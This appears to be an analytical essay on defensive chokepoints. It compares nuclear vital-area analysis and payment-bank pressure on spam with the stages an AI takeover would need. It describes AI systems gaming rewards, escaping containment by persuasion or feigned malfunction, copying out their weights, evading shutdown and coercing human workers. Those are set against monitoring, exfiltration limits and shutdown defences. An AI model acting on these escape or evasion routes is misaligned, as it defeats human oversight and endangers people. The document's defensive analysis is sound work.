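Varnado and Whitehead illustrate step 6 with a diesel generator that supplies electricity in an emergency. A saboteur could disable its control power from four places: its battery room, its switchgear room, the reactor control room and the cable spreading room. Suppose the plant has a second generator with its own battery and switchgear rooms, but both generators depend on the same control room and cable spreading room. Suppose also that either generator can keep the core cool, and that the saboteur has already cut the plant off from the grid. The target sets are then

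- the control room
- the cable spreading room
- either of generator A's own rooms together with either of generator B's (four pairs)

There are two candidate vital area sets:

- the control room, the cable spreading room and both of generator A's rooms
- the control room, the cable spreading room and both of generator B's rooms

A room that forms a target set by itself has to be in every candidate set. The plant also has to guard everything that belongs to one generator. Guarding both battery rooms instead would protect just as many rooms, but a saboteur could still disable both generators from the two switchgear rooms.

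Varnado and Ortiz applied the method to several real plants. Each plant had 20 to 40 areas from which a saboteur could contribute to a release. In three to seven of these, the saboteur could cause a release from that area alone, and the other areas formed about 50 to 90 combinations that would also be enough. There were millions of combinations of individual acts, so listing areas instead of acts made the list short enough to read.

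It also makes the list less sensitive to omissions. If the analysts overlook one way of wrecking a pump, a guarded door still stops a saboteur who has to stand next to the pump to do it. In the example takeover tree, a measure at the developer's outgoing network connections would have a similar advantage, because an AI system has to send its copy through one of them, however it gets that far.

The advantage disappears when someone can act from a distance. Varnado and Whitehead therefore tell analysts to look for cables that run through other rooms, drains that could carry a flood, air ducts that could carry smoke, and remote cyberattacks. Analysts can still miss some of these, and Varnado and Ortiz admitted that results might depend heavily on the analyst. They built a library of standard subtrees for pumps, valves and cooling loops, which made omissions less likely and cut the work from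 several months to a few weeks. Even so, according to Sandia National Laboratories' training course *An Introduction to Vital Area Identification* (2005), success depends more on the specialists' skill and knowledge than on the method.

### Choosing a set and trusting it

Varnado and Whitehead suggest rating each candidate set on safety, on the ease, effectiveness and cost of protecting it, and on the reliability of the equipment inside. Locked doors can slow operators who need to reach equipment in an emergency, but unlocking every door in an emergency could help a saboteur who caused it. Guards' gunfire could damage instruments or burst a steam line. One set of rooms may already have bullet-resisting walls, while another would need rebuilding.

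A minimal set has no spare, so the reliability of the protected equipment matters. Varnado and Whitehead let analysts assume that no equipment breaks down by chance during an attack. If the plant guards only generator A's rooms and generator A fails on the day of an attack, a saboteur needs to reach only one of generator B's rooms. The same is true while generator A is being repaired, so the plant may have to guard generator B's rooms during planned maintenance. For more protection, the plant could guard both generators all the time, which would raise the number of guarded rooms in the example from four to six. Hockert and Beck (2005), in *A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities*, also discuss adding areas to the minimal set, such as those with equipment for managing accidents.

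Other assumptions make the plant guard more than it might need to. The analysts assume that the plant loses its outside electricity at the worst possible moment, and that it loses all equipment outside the fence unless that equipment would make things worse by running. In the generator example, every target set depends on cutting the plant off from the grid, so the grid connection alone would be a blocking set. But plant guards can't protect hundreds of kilometres of power lines, so the plant has to defend a stage that attackers can get through in more ways.

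The analysts can count on an operator's action, such as repairing damage, only if there is time for it, people can reach the place safely, the saboteur can't interfere, the equipment is ready, and the staff have practised an approved procedure in similar conditions.

Step 5 works in the other direction, because an act drops out of the tree if the analysts wrongly judge it to be beyond the saboteur. Varnado and Whitehead leave this step until the tree is complete, so that the analysts can restore the act if the expected attacker changes. For new plants, Sandia's course also recommends that owners plan for an attacker whose description will hold for the life of the plant, which may be 40 years or more, because guards can change their tactics much more easily than owners can move walls.

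### What regulators did with the method

By the early 1980s, analysts had applied the method to every nuclear power plant in the United States. Regulators were slower to let plants protect only a minimal set. In 1985, an NRC committee recommended defining vital areas as the set that must be protected to prevent sabotage, instead of all the areas with safety-related equipment. The NRC considered this but didn't formally adopt it. In 1999, the commissioners asked their staff to plan a similar change to the regulations, due in 2002. The attacks of September 11, 2001 disrupted that work, as the NRC ordered immediate security improvements and reviewed its whole safeguards programme. It returned to the subject when companies began applying to build new reactors, and Sandia's updated guidance followed in 2008, 29 years after Varnado and Ortiz's paper.

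In 1999, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommended that safety and security specialists work together to identify the "minimum complement of equipment, systems or devices" that needs protection against sabotage. Hockert and Beck wrote their method to meet this recommendation, with help from a panel of IAEA experts that met in Vienna in 2002 and 2003. By June 2005, the IAEA had a draft guide of its own.

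The evidence that vital areas prevent sabotage is mostly logical. If the tree is complete and the barriers hold, no saboteur can finish any route. Varnado and Whitehead cite no real attack that tested a vital area set, and few people have ever tried to sabotage a nuclear plant. The target sets also help in planning exercises, including mock attacks on the plant. These exercises can test whether the guards keep intruders out of the chosen rooms, but they are a much weaker test of whether the analysts chose the right rooms, because the attackers' targets come from the same tree.

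### The narrowest stage of the spam business

A shop that sells counterfeit pills through spam needs someone to send the emails, a web address, a computer to host the site, a way to take payments and a supplier to ship the goods. Every stage is required, but most attempts to fight spam had concentrated on filtering email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the stage with the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, traced the computers and companies behind the sites, and bought goods to see who handled the payments.

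| Stage | Who served it | Replacing a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | one Russian registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised addresses | under $1 per address in bulk, from about 900 accredited registrars |
| Hosting | one Romanian company ran just over 10% of the web servers | as little as $30 a month |
| Card payments | 13 banks in 76 purchases, with three banks serving over 95% of the advertised goods | days or weeks, with set-up fees and withheld income |
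| Goods | 13 suppliers | probably easy |

A defender could not have chosen between banks and suppliers of goods by number alone, since there were 13 of each, but sellers had more trouble replacing a bank. When a customer pays by card, the seller's bank collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. If the customer disputes the charge and the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank loses the money. Few banks knowingly accept such risky sellers, and those that do often withhold part of the seller's income, commonly 10% for three to six months.

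Levchenko and colleagues kept buying from the main sellers for four months after the study. Many of the sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list. This supported the researchers' view that sellers had few alternative banks, though nobody had yet tried to close the banking stage.

They thought pressuring the sellers' banks would probably be too slow, since sellers might open new accounts faster than defenders could close the old ones. They proposed instead that American customers' banks refuse to settle certain payments with blacklisted banks. A small number of test purchases could keep the blacklist up to date, and US card issuers had already been restricted from settling some online gambling payments in much the same way.

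### What pressure on the banks achieved

In practice, companies whose products the sellers were copying pressured the sellers' banks through the card networks. A company made a test purchase for a few tens of dollars, traced the account that received the money and complained to the network. The network then demanded action from the bank, which risked fines and ultimately the loss of its right to serve card merchants. Visa strengthened these rules in June 2011, and in September an industry coalition against counterfeiting announced a shared system for reporting sites.

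McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the effect in *Priceless* (2012). Several of them had worked on the earlier study. They followed 40 programmes, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission for bringing in customers. Of these, 25 sold medicines and 15 sold counterfeit software. Over about two years, the researchers attempted 676 purchases and completed 429, which went through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints.

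The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

| | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
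| No more successful purchases | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

The complaints clearly pushed programmes out of their banks. Changing banks costs a seller much more than opening another account at the same one, because the old bank often keeps the income it has withheld, which could exceed $1 million. But these figures show little sign that complaints stopped programmes from selling medicines, since the share with no more successful purchases was slightly lower after a complaint. For software, that share roughly doubled, but this represents only six accounts. Some purchases may also have failed because sellers recognised the researchers as test buyers and refused their orders.

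The strongest evidence for an effect on counterfeit software comes from its sellers. The campaign against them began in November 2011, and Savage (2013), in a set of slides, identifies Microsoft as the company behind it. Within weeks, one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, someone reported that all the software programmes had closed. The purchases only partly support this account, because some sites continued to sell through new banks. One of the sellers' main banks also collapsed around the same time for unrelated reasons.

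McCoy and colleagues attribute the success to persistence. The software company targeted every programme and went after each new account, so any bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble. Complaints about medicines were less comprehensive, and the medicine business was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable. Closing some of the payment routes made sales more expensive but left others open.

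### How the sellers adapted

The sellers tried to stop the complaints as well as replace the accounts. A complaint depended on a successful test purchase, so some medicine programmes began phoning new customers, asking for scans of identity documents, or blocking cards from banks that had issued cards to test buyers. One programme asked for a prescription, apparently for the first time. These checks also drove away real customers. A spammer for a programme that had started requiring photo identification reported that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.

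Complaints also had to come from the brand's owner. Two software programmes kept their bank accounts by removing the complaining company's products from their shops while continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. Some medicine sellers replaced brand names with generic ones, offering sildenafil citrate instead of Viagra. Closing these accounts would have required complaints from other companies. This is the problem of several defenders again, because each company had a reason to protect only its own products.

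Other sellers hid what they were selling. Every card payment has a code for the type of business, and Visa can impose heavy fines for a false one. In 2010, nearly 90% of the medicine payments had the correct code. After Visa singled out the codes for pharmacies, sellers began posing as grocers or cosmetics shops, and in the last two months of the study about 70% of the payments had a false code. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Such accounts were easier to shut down, because the false description was itself a violation and the complaint no longer had to come from a brand owner.

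A few sellers gave up on cards and tried money transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin. McCoy and others had earlier found that a large online pharmacy received more than 95% of its revenue through card networks, so these methods were poor substitutes. By all accounts, the software sellers who tried them did badly.

The payment stage was still narrow, but it needed constant effort to keep closed. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders take 30 days to close an account and the seller takes 14 days to replace it. The seller can then take payments 30 days out of every 44, or about 68% of the time. If it keeps accounts at two banks and the closures are independent, at least one is open about 90% of the time. Cutting the time to closure to 7 days would reduce these figures to 33% with one bank and 56% with two. A web address that the seller can replace within an hour is open almost all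 the time, however quickly defenders act. A stage's price therefore has to include the cost of closing it again whenever the attacker finds a replacement.

The narrow stage also attracted new suppliers, because so many sellers needed a way through it that someone could earn a living by providing one. USENIX (2016), an association for computing professionals, announced a talk on "bullet-proof" card-processing services, which offered counterfeiters payment accounts that could withstand complaints. As brand owners stepped up their efforts against counterfeiting, online shops selling counterfeit goods had come to depend on these services for their profits.

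### A plant and a market

A saboteur can't add a room to a power plant. The owner has drawings and can check them by walking through the plant, and the analysts can update the tree when the plant changes. But the sellers could open accounts in another country, disguise their business or pay a specialist to find a bank. A list of the banks they used in 2010 showed where the stage was narrow that year, but not every way through it.

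Defenders of the two systems also needed different amounts of success. Spam is a business, so interrupting it for a few weeks or adding a cost to every sale could be enough to make a programme close. The campaign could therefore do a lot of good without fully closing the payment stage. Defenders of a nuclear plant can't accept even occasional successful sabotage, and defenders against a takeover can't accept occasional success either. For an AI system that needs only one success, an account that is open 68% of the time counts as open, unless the system needs it for longer than the account lasts.

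The companies got quick feedback, an advantage the plants lack. By making another test purchase, they could learn within weeks whether a complaint had worked and whether the seller had found a new route. The plants have a much more complete list of routes, but almost no attacks to show whether any are missing.

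## Which steps would every AI takeover need, and how many ways lead through them?

Researchers found the narrow stage of spam by buying goods and tracing the payments. There has been no AI takeover to trace, so its stages have to come from argument. Several groups have published lists of what a takeover or an AI catastrophe would require. A requirement on every list is a better candidate for the defender's money than a requirement on only one.

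### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one much-discussed scenario. People build a "seed AI", which improves its own hardware or software again and again. This takeoff produces a superintelligence, meaning an AI system significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. All six of these conditions must hold:

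1. Superintelligence through takeoff is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains its decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum divide conditions 2, 3 and 4 into branches, which the defender has to deal with. If each condition were a single step, the tree would have one route and six blocking sets of one step each.

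A seed AI could come about in seven ways. It could be a network of AI systems, some other AI with general human-level ability, an AI specialized in AI research, a partial copy of the human brain, another new design, a complete brain emulation, or something else. Emulation requires scanning a brain, digitizing the scan and running the result, so the defender could stop it at any of these three steps. The other six ways have one step each. Closing condition 2 therefore means blocking seven steps, one for each way.

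For condition 3, the text gives two different gates. It first says that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if people fail to contain the superintelligence, but the next sentence requires the AI to take off *and* to be uncontained. Takeoff can happen in six ways, since it can be fast or gradual and can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. The superintelligence can be uncontained in two ways, because its developers used no containment or because it escaped. With an AND gate there are 6 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the defender can block them all by blocking the two ways it can be uncontained. With an OR gate the defender has to block all eight ways. The AND gate fits the paper's definition of containment better, because a superintelligence that people have contained has no decisive advantage.

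Condition 4 covers three kinds of attempt at safe goals: mathematical proof before launch, training the AI's goals during a slow takeoff, and anything else. Each can fail in five ways (nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens), either before or during takeoff, which makes ten ways for each. One successful attempt should be enough to make the goals safe, so the condition holds only if all three fail. That puts them under an AND gate, with 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations.

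| Condition | Combinations that meet it | Steps in its smallest blocking set |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence is possible | 1 | 1 |
| 2. People create a seed AI | 7 | 7 |
| 3. Containment fails | 12 | 2 |
| 4. Attempts at safe goals fail | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Nothing deters it | 1 | 1 |

On this reading, the tree has 84,000 routes but only 11 blocking sets. Money gives a defender little help with the three smallest sets. Nobody can pay to make superintelligence impossible, and condition 5 depends on what the AI turns out to be like. People might be able to deter the AI, but Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI with a decisive advantage could not be deterred.

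The next smallest set is the pair of containment steps, but one of them combines several ways to escape. An AI might persuade its keepers, use a means of contact that the designers hadn't thought of, or pretend to malfunction so that someone switches the containment off. A tree that listed these separately would show more steps for the defender to harden. Three of the seven ways to a seed AI are catch-alls for "other" designs, and a defender can't harden a step against a design that nobody has described.

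The paper also adds safety measures to the tree. Boards that review risky research could help at two stages, by making every path to a seed AI harder and by making it harder for developers to go without containment. A board could more easily find a large project to copy parts of the brain than an AI that emerged from existing networks. A board in one country also can't review work in another, and it might miss a secret project.

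#### When the gate is unknown

Barrett and Baum offer another version of condition 4 that lists safety measures instead of kinds of failure. Developers can build four types of measure into the seed AI (safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and others) and can also take measures during takeoff. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or whether all are necessary, so the diagram has two gates labelled "AND/OR?". The table shows how many measures must work depending on whether each gate is an AND or an OR, counting the measures during takeoff as one.

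| Measures needed in the seed AI | Measures needed overall | Fewest that must work |
|---|---|---|
| any one of the four | either before or during takeoff | 1 |
| all four | either before or during takeoff | 1 |
| any one of the four | both before and during takeoff | 2 |
| all four | both before and during takeoff | 5 |

The paper suggests giving each combination of gates a probability. A defender could then weigh purchases across the four trees, as they would across trees with and without a hidden way.

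### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the defender's side. Their argument for catastrophe has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each premise can fail in two ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
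- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have such goals.

Destruction requires all four stories to fail, so each one is a blocking set. The philosophers raise a difficulty for each. Progress in AI and the money behind it count against a technical plateau. A ban needs the whole world to agree, though every country and company gains by continuing. Competition for resources and people's efforts to control AI could bring its goals into conflict with theirs. Oversight has to become more reliable as systems become more powerful, and there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

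The chance of destruction is the product of the four stories' chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier stories have already failed. If every story has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each it is one in ten thousand, and at 10% each about 66%. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance, oversight 40%, a ban 20% and a technical plateau 10% gets 21.6%.

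Two figures from Cappelen and colleagues need correcting. For a pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, they put the chance of destruction at about 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). They also say the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. That ratio is between the two chances of destruction, and the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

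The stories can make each other less likely, unlike the steps of the example tree. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, which a safety technology prevents. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. An accident might have led to a ban. Suppose better oversight lowers the chance that oversight fails from 0.5 to 0.4, but the lack of accidents raises the chance of there being no ban from 0.5 to 0.7. The product of the two rises from 0.25 to 0.28, so the spending has increased the risk. The philosophers don't conclude that people should allow accidents, since preventing one also prevents its direct harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They suggest that some safety work should aim at "accident leveraging", which means making a ban more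 likely after an accident or a near miss.

### Extinction and control

In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tested this on nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, asking whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try.

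Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8 billion people, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999%. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come close, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

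The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The scenarios don't all depend equally on this list. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025), an account of the report, includes the ability to survive without human maintainers among the requirements for the pathogen, because the AI would have to finish off the survivors. For heating the planet, it lists only large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective as minimum capabilities. The greenhouse gases persist for hundreds or thousands of years, according to Scientific American, so an AI system that had released enough of them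 might not need to outlast the people it was killing.

Critics of the report objected that it limits a very capable system to three methods that people have already thought of. This is the problem of hidden ways again. They also argued that an AI system could take control without killing most people. Conquerors usually win by showing that resistance is hopeless. The Netherlands, with nearly nine million people, surrendered in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about a thousand. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction later, by any method, or never.

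This second objection removes a stage from the tree. A takeover leaves people alive, and they can be threatened, paid or deceived into maintaining power stations and replacing chips. An AI system that aims to rule can therefore do without RAND's fourth requirement, which applies to a system that aims to kill everyone. RAND's first requirement also becomes easier to meet, because far more goals could lead a system to seek control than to seek extinction.

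The table sets the three lists side by side.

| Requirement | Barrett and Baum | Cappelen and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI is possible | condition 1 | no technical plateau | assumed |
| People build it | condition 2 | no ban | assumed |
| It has dangerous goals | conditions 4 and 5 | alignment fails | the objective |
| People fail to contain, detect or stop it | condition 3 | oversight fails | persuasion and concealment |
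| Nothing deters it | condition 6 | not listed | not listed |
| It controls physical systems | part of its decisive advantage | part of being extremely powerful | listed |
| It can do without people | not listed | not listed | listed |

All three lists include dangerous goals and a failure of human control. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Cappelen and colleagues and Barrett and Baum draw on some of the same earlier writing. Their trees also have different top events, and neither is quite the same as that of a takeover tree. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but they exclude a future in which AI systems merely hold political control. Barrett and Baum assume in their paper that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage isn't in itself a catastrophe.

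Some losses of control might not pass through any of the example's stages in the expected way. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), an incident response plan, describes "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI systems across critical sectors over several years, lose their own skills and let oversight decay. The AI wouldn't need to escape or use weapons, because people would already have handed it the work and couldn't run the institutions without it. A defender who spent the whole budget on the example's stage 1 would have little protection against this. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, models sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. For harms that arise from feedback and from many small failures interacting, Chin recommends methods that study the whole system instead of traditional ones that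 follow a chain of events.

### Chains with probabilities

More recent models describe shorter attacks in more detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, presents fault trees as a way to find minimal cut sets and estimate probabilities.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI. Each model multiplies four factors:

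expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods grouped into 14 tactics. Expert reviewers checked a baseline without AI, and the team then estimated how each factor would change as AI systems score higher on two tests of hacking skill. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the models, and language models acting as experts gave estimates for the rest.

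In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. Systems that could reliably do every task in the two tests would raise it significantly further. No single factor explained the increase. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage than about the chance of success. The simulated experts predicted a smaller rise in total risk than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

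A takeover tree covers only one of the four factors, the chance of success. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, expected damage quadruples, but an analyst who looks only at the tree sees it double. For a takeover, the most important missing factor is the number of attempts.

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) models something closer to the first stage of a takeover, using an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as its basis. An incident happens only if five events all occur:

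1. The AI agent games its reward, earning a high score in a way its trainers didn't intend.
2. It escapes containment.
3. It gains access that it can use.
4. It persists.
5. Detection fails.

The chance of an incident is the product of the five events' probabilities, each estimated given the events before it. If each were 0.5, for example, the product would be about 3%. The simulation runs the chain many times and counts the runs in which all five events occur. As drawn, the chain has one route, and stopping any one of its five steps blocks it. It therefore shows the defender where to intervene, but not how many ways lead through each event.

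The model uses a logistic curve, a common choice, to keep each probability between 0 and 1. If a measure lowers the input to that curve, one unit of it takes an event from 0.9 to 0.77, removing 15% of the chance, but takes an event from 0.1 to 0.04, removing 61%. Hardening is therefore most effective at the event that is already least likely, and each further unit removes a larger share of the remaining chance. On such a curve, unlike the exponential one, a defender should concentrate the money even if all five events cost the same to harden.

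In 2026, agents from several AI companies reached outside computer systems during tests. These cases must have shared one stage, in which the agent used a connection out of its test environment. They needn't have shared the other stages, since an agent can use an open connection without gaming its reward and can cause harm without persisting for long. Someone may have left the connection open by mistake, or the agent may have found a flaw in a barrier or misused a channel it needed for its task. Cutting every connection would close all three routes, but testers then couldn't study how agents behave on the internet. Each company also controls only its own test environments, so one careful company doesn't close this stage for the others.

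### Four stages a defender could hold

The lists above are too general to guide spending on specific defences. Four narrower stages appear in defence proposals. The table counts only the ways through each stage that are easy to name, so the counts are minimums.

| Stage | Ways through it | Main measure | What physics requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power outside the developer's control | 4: renting it, hacking it, borrowing it from accomplices, running on customers' machines | tracking advanced chips, with power to switch them off | some computing power, anywhere |
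| Possession of the model's weights | 5: the AI copies them out, an insider takes them, outsiders steal them, the developer publishes them, someone trains an equivalent | security around the files and the outgoing connections | weights wherever the model runs |
| Synthetic DNA for a pathogen | 4: a supplier misses the order, a supplier doesn't screen, the attacker has its own machine, the attacker starts from an existing sample | screening of orders | nothing, for takeovers without a pathogen |
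| Independence from human industry | 1: machines that do all the upkeep | keeping people in essential work | upkeep by someone |

#### Computing power

Any AI takeover needs computing power, because an AI system is a program and programs need hardware. The scenarios add the condition that this computing power be "outside the developer's control", but a system that runs undetected on its developer's own computers (step a2 of the example tree) doesn't need outside hardware. Watching outside computers therefore makes a1 harder but leaves a2 open.

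The hardware is easier to track than most things an attacker needs. Cappelen and colleagues note that the special chips for large AI models are scarce and extremely hard to make, and that there are proposals to monitor them so that governments could restrict their use. Others have suggested inventories, checks on shipments and chips that report their location. How well a register of chips would work depends on how many a system needs to be dangerous. If the register covered 95% of advanced chips, the unregistered 5% wouldn't be enough for a system that needed 10%, but would be five times what a system that needed 1% required. Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training one, so a register is a stronger defence against building a more powerful system than against hiding an existing one.

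Finding the hardware is only part of stopping a rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes a short window in which a rogue system is strategically capable but still depends on computing and network resources that people can identify. Its proposals for this window include dividing or shutting down networks, denying the system computing infrastructure and coordinating across countries. Governments would need the legal authority to order emergency shutdowns, and the means to divide networks, before the window opened. If the system keeps trying, containment may only delay a loss of control, but the delay would give defenders time for other measures.

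*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control could fail, gives four requirements for intervention. People must be able to observe the dangerous activity, identify its sources, and interrupt the right components while essential services continue, and someone must have effective authority to act. The paper gives no formula for combining these factors, but if all four are necessary, the attacker can prevent a shutdown by defeating any one of them. If each were met 80% of the time, independently, a shutdown would work only about 41% of the time.

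The last factor accounts for much of the cost. Switching off a data centre that runs only one experimental model would do little harm, but switching off hardware that hospitals, banks and power grids also use would do immediate harm, and officials might hesitate until it was too late. Paying in advance for backup systems that work without AI makes it easier to order a shutdown. These backups cost more as people move more services onto the same hardware.

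#### The model's weights

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training has set, and these have to be wherever the model runs. Only some takeover scenarios require the weights to leave the developer, because an agent can reach outside systems and give orders through ordinary connections while its weights stay in the developer's data centre.

Security around the weights makes three of the five ways in the table harder. It does nothing once a developer has published the weights or someone else has trained an equally capable model. Defending this stage is therefore worth the money only for models that are well ahead of the ones anyone can download, and only while they stay ahead.

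The cost of protecting model weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Murray and colleagues rank attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable state institutions. A defence that stops second-level attackers may not slow fifth-level ones. An AI system working inside its developer's network doesn't fit the scale well, because it may already have access that an outsider would have to gain.

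The same paper gives some reason to concentrate on stopping data from leaving. In its models, AI helps attackers more with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing damage than with the other eleven tactics, which include carrying data out. This is only a hint, because the advantage varies a lot within each tactic and the estimates are for human attackers using AI tools. The size of the files also helps the defender. If the AI's weights fill one terabyte and the developer lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold them, copying everything would take 100 days, during which someone might notice. This limit is somewhat inconvenient for the developer's staff, and would be more of a burden if the same computers had to send large amounts of data to customers. The limit is also less effective if the AI can compress its weights or make do with a smaller version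 of itself.

#### Synthetic DNA

A takeover doesn't have to involve a pathogen, so this is one way through the example's stage 2, not a stage of its own. Even for a pathogen it isn't strictly necessary, because an attacker could alter an existing sample.

The pathogen route has required stages of its own. According to The Sociable, RAND's team thought an AI system would have to acquire, design, process, weaponise and deploy the pathogen, and would need human helpers or generally capable robots for the physical work. Defenders could stop the attack at any of these points, so DNA screening competes for money with measures against the others. Screening acts early and affects few legitimate customers, whereas a measure against deployment would have to protect people almost everywhere.

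Partial coverage is much less useful for DNA than for chips because an attacker needs only a small quantity of DNA. Suppose companies with 90% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. An order placed at random would get through about 15% of the time, but an attacker who picks a company that doesn't screen would get through every time. Extending screening from 90% to 99% of the market doesn't stop that attacker if it can find a company in the remaining 1%. Money is better spent on a rule that binds every supplier and on safeguards for the machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. An attacker might also divide a sequence among several companies so that no single order looks dangerous, and screeners can't detect this unless they share information about orders.

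In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that could overheat the planet and improving pandemic surveillance. In the example tree, each measure would make a different way through stage 2 harder, but other ways would stay open. The measures also reduce the danger from people, with or without AI, a benefit left out of a budget that covers only takeovers.

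#### Human industry

Any AI system needs upkeep to last, because chips wear out and power stations need repairs, but people could do that work. RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, concluded that if a pathogen killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. A system planning extinction therefore needs machines that can run power grids, mines, factories and chip plants before it acts. A system planning to rule can skip this step by getting people to do the work through threats, payment or deception.

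On the extinction route, few ways lead through this stage, and the machines would have to replace a large part of the world's industry, including the factories that make the machines. One laboratory or data centre wouldn't be enough. Replacing that much industry would be difficult to hide and would take longer than a theft or a cyberattack.

People now block this stage at almost no cost, because nobody has built such machines. Later, companies and countries will give up income when they keep people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply. A rule that chip factories or power grids must keep staff who can run them by hand would cost the owners money every year, and a country that adopted it alone would be at a disadvantage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also describes how people lose skills they don't use. Staff who only watch the machines may not be able to run a power grid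 when they have to, so the owners would have to pay for regular practice.

The example tree oversimplifies this stage. If c1 stands for machines that do all the upkeep, a second way, c2, could stand for people who keep working under threat. Adding c2 with a hardening price of 100 raises the stage price from 200 to 300. Protecting workers from threats would require measures other than limits on automation, such as secure ways to report coercion and police who don't rely on the same AI system.
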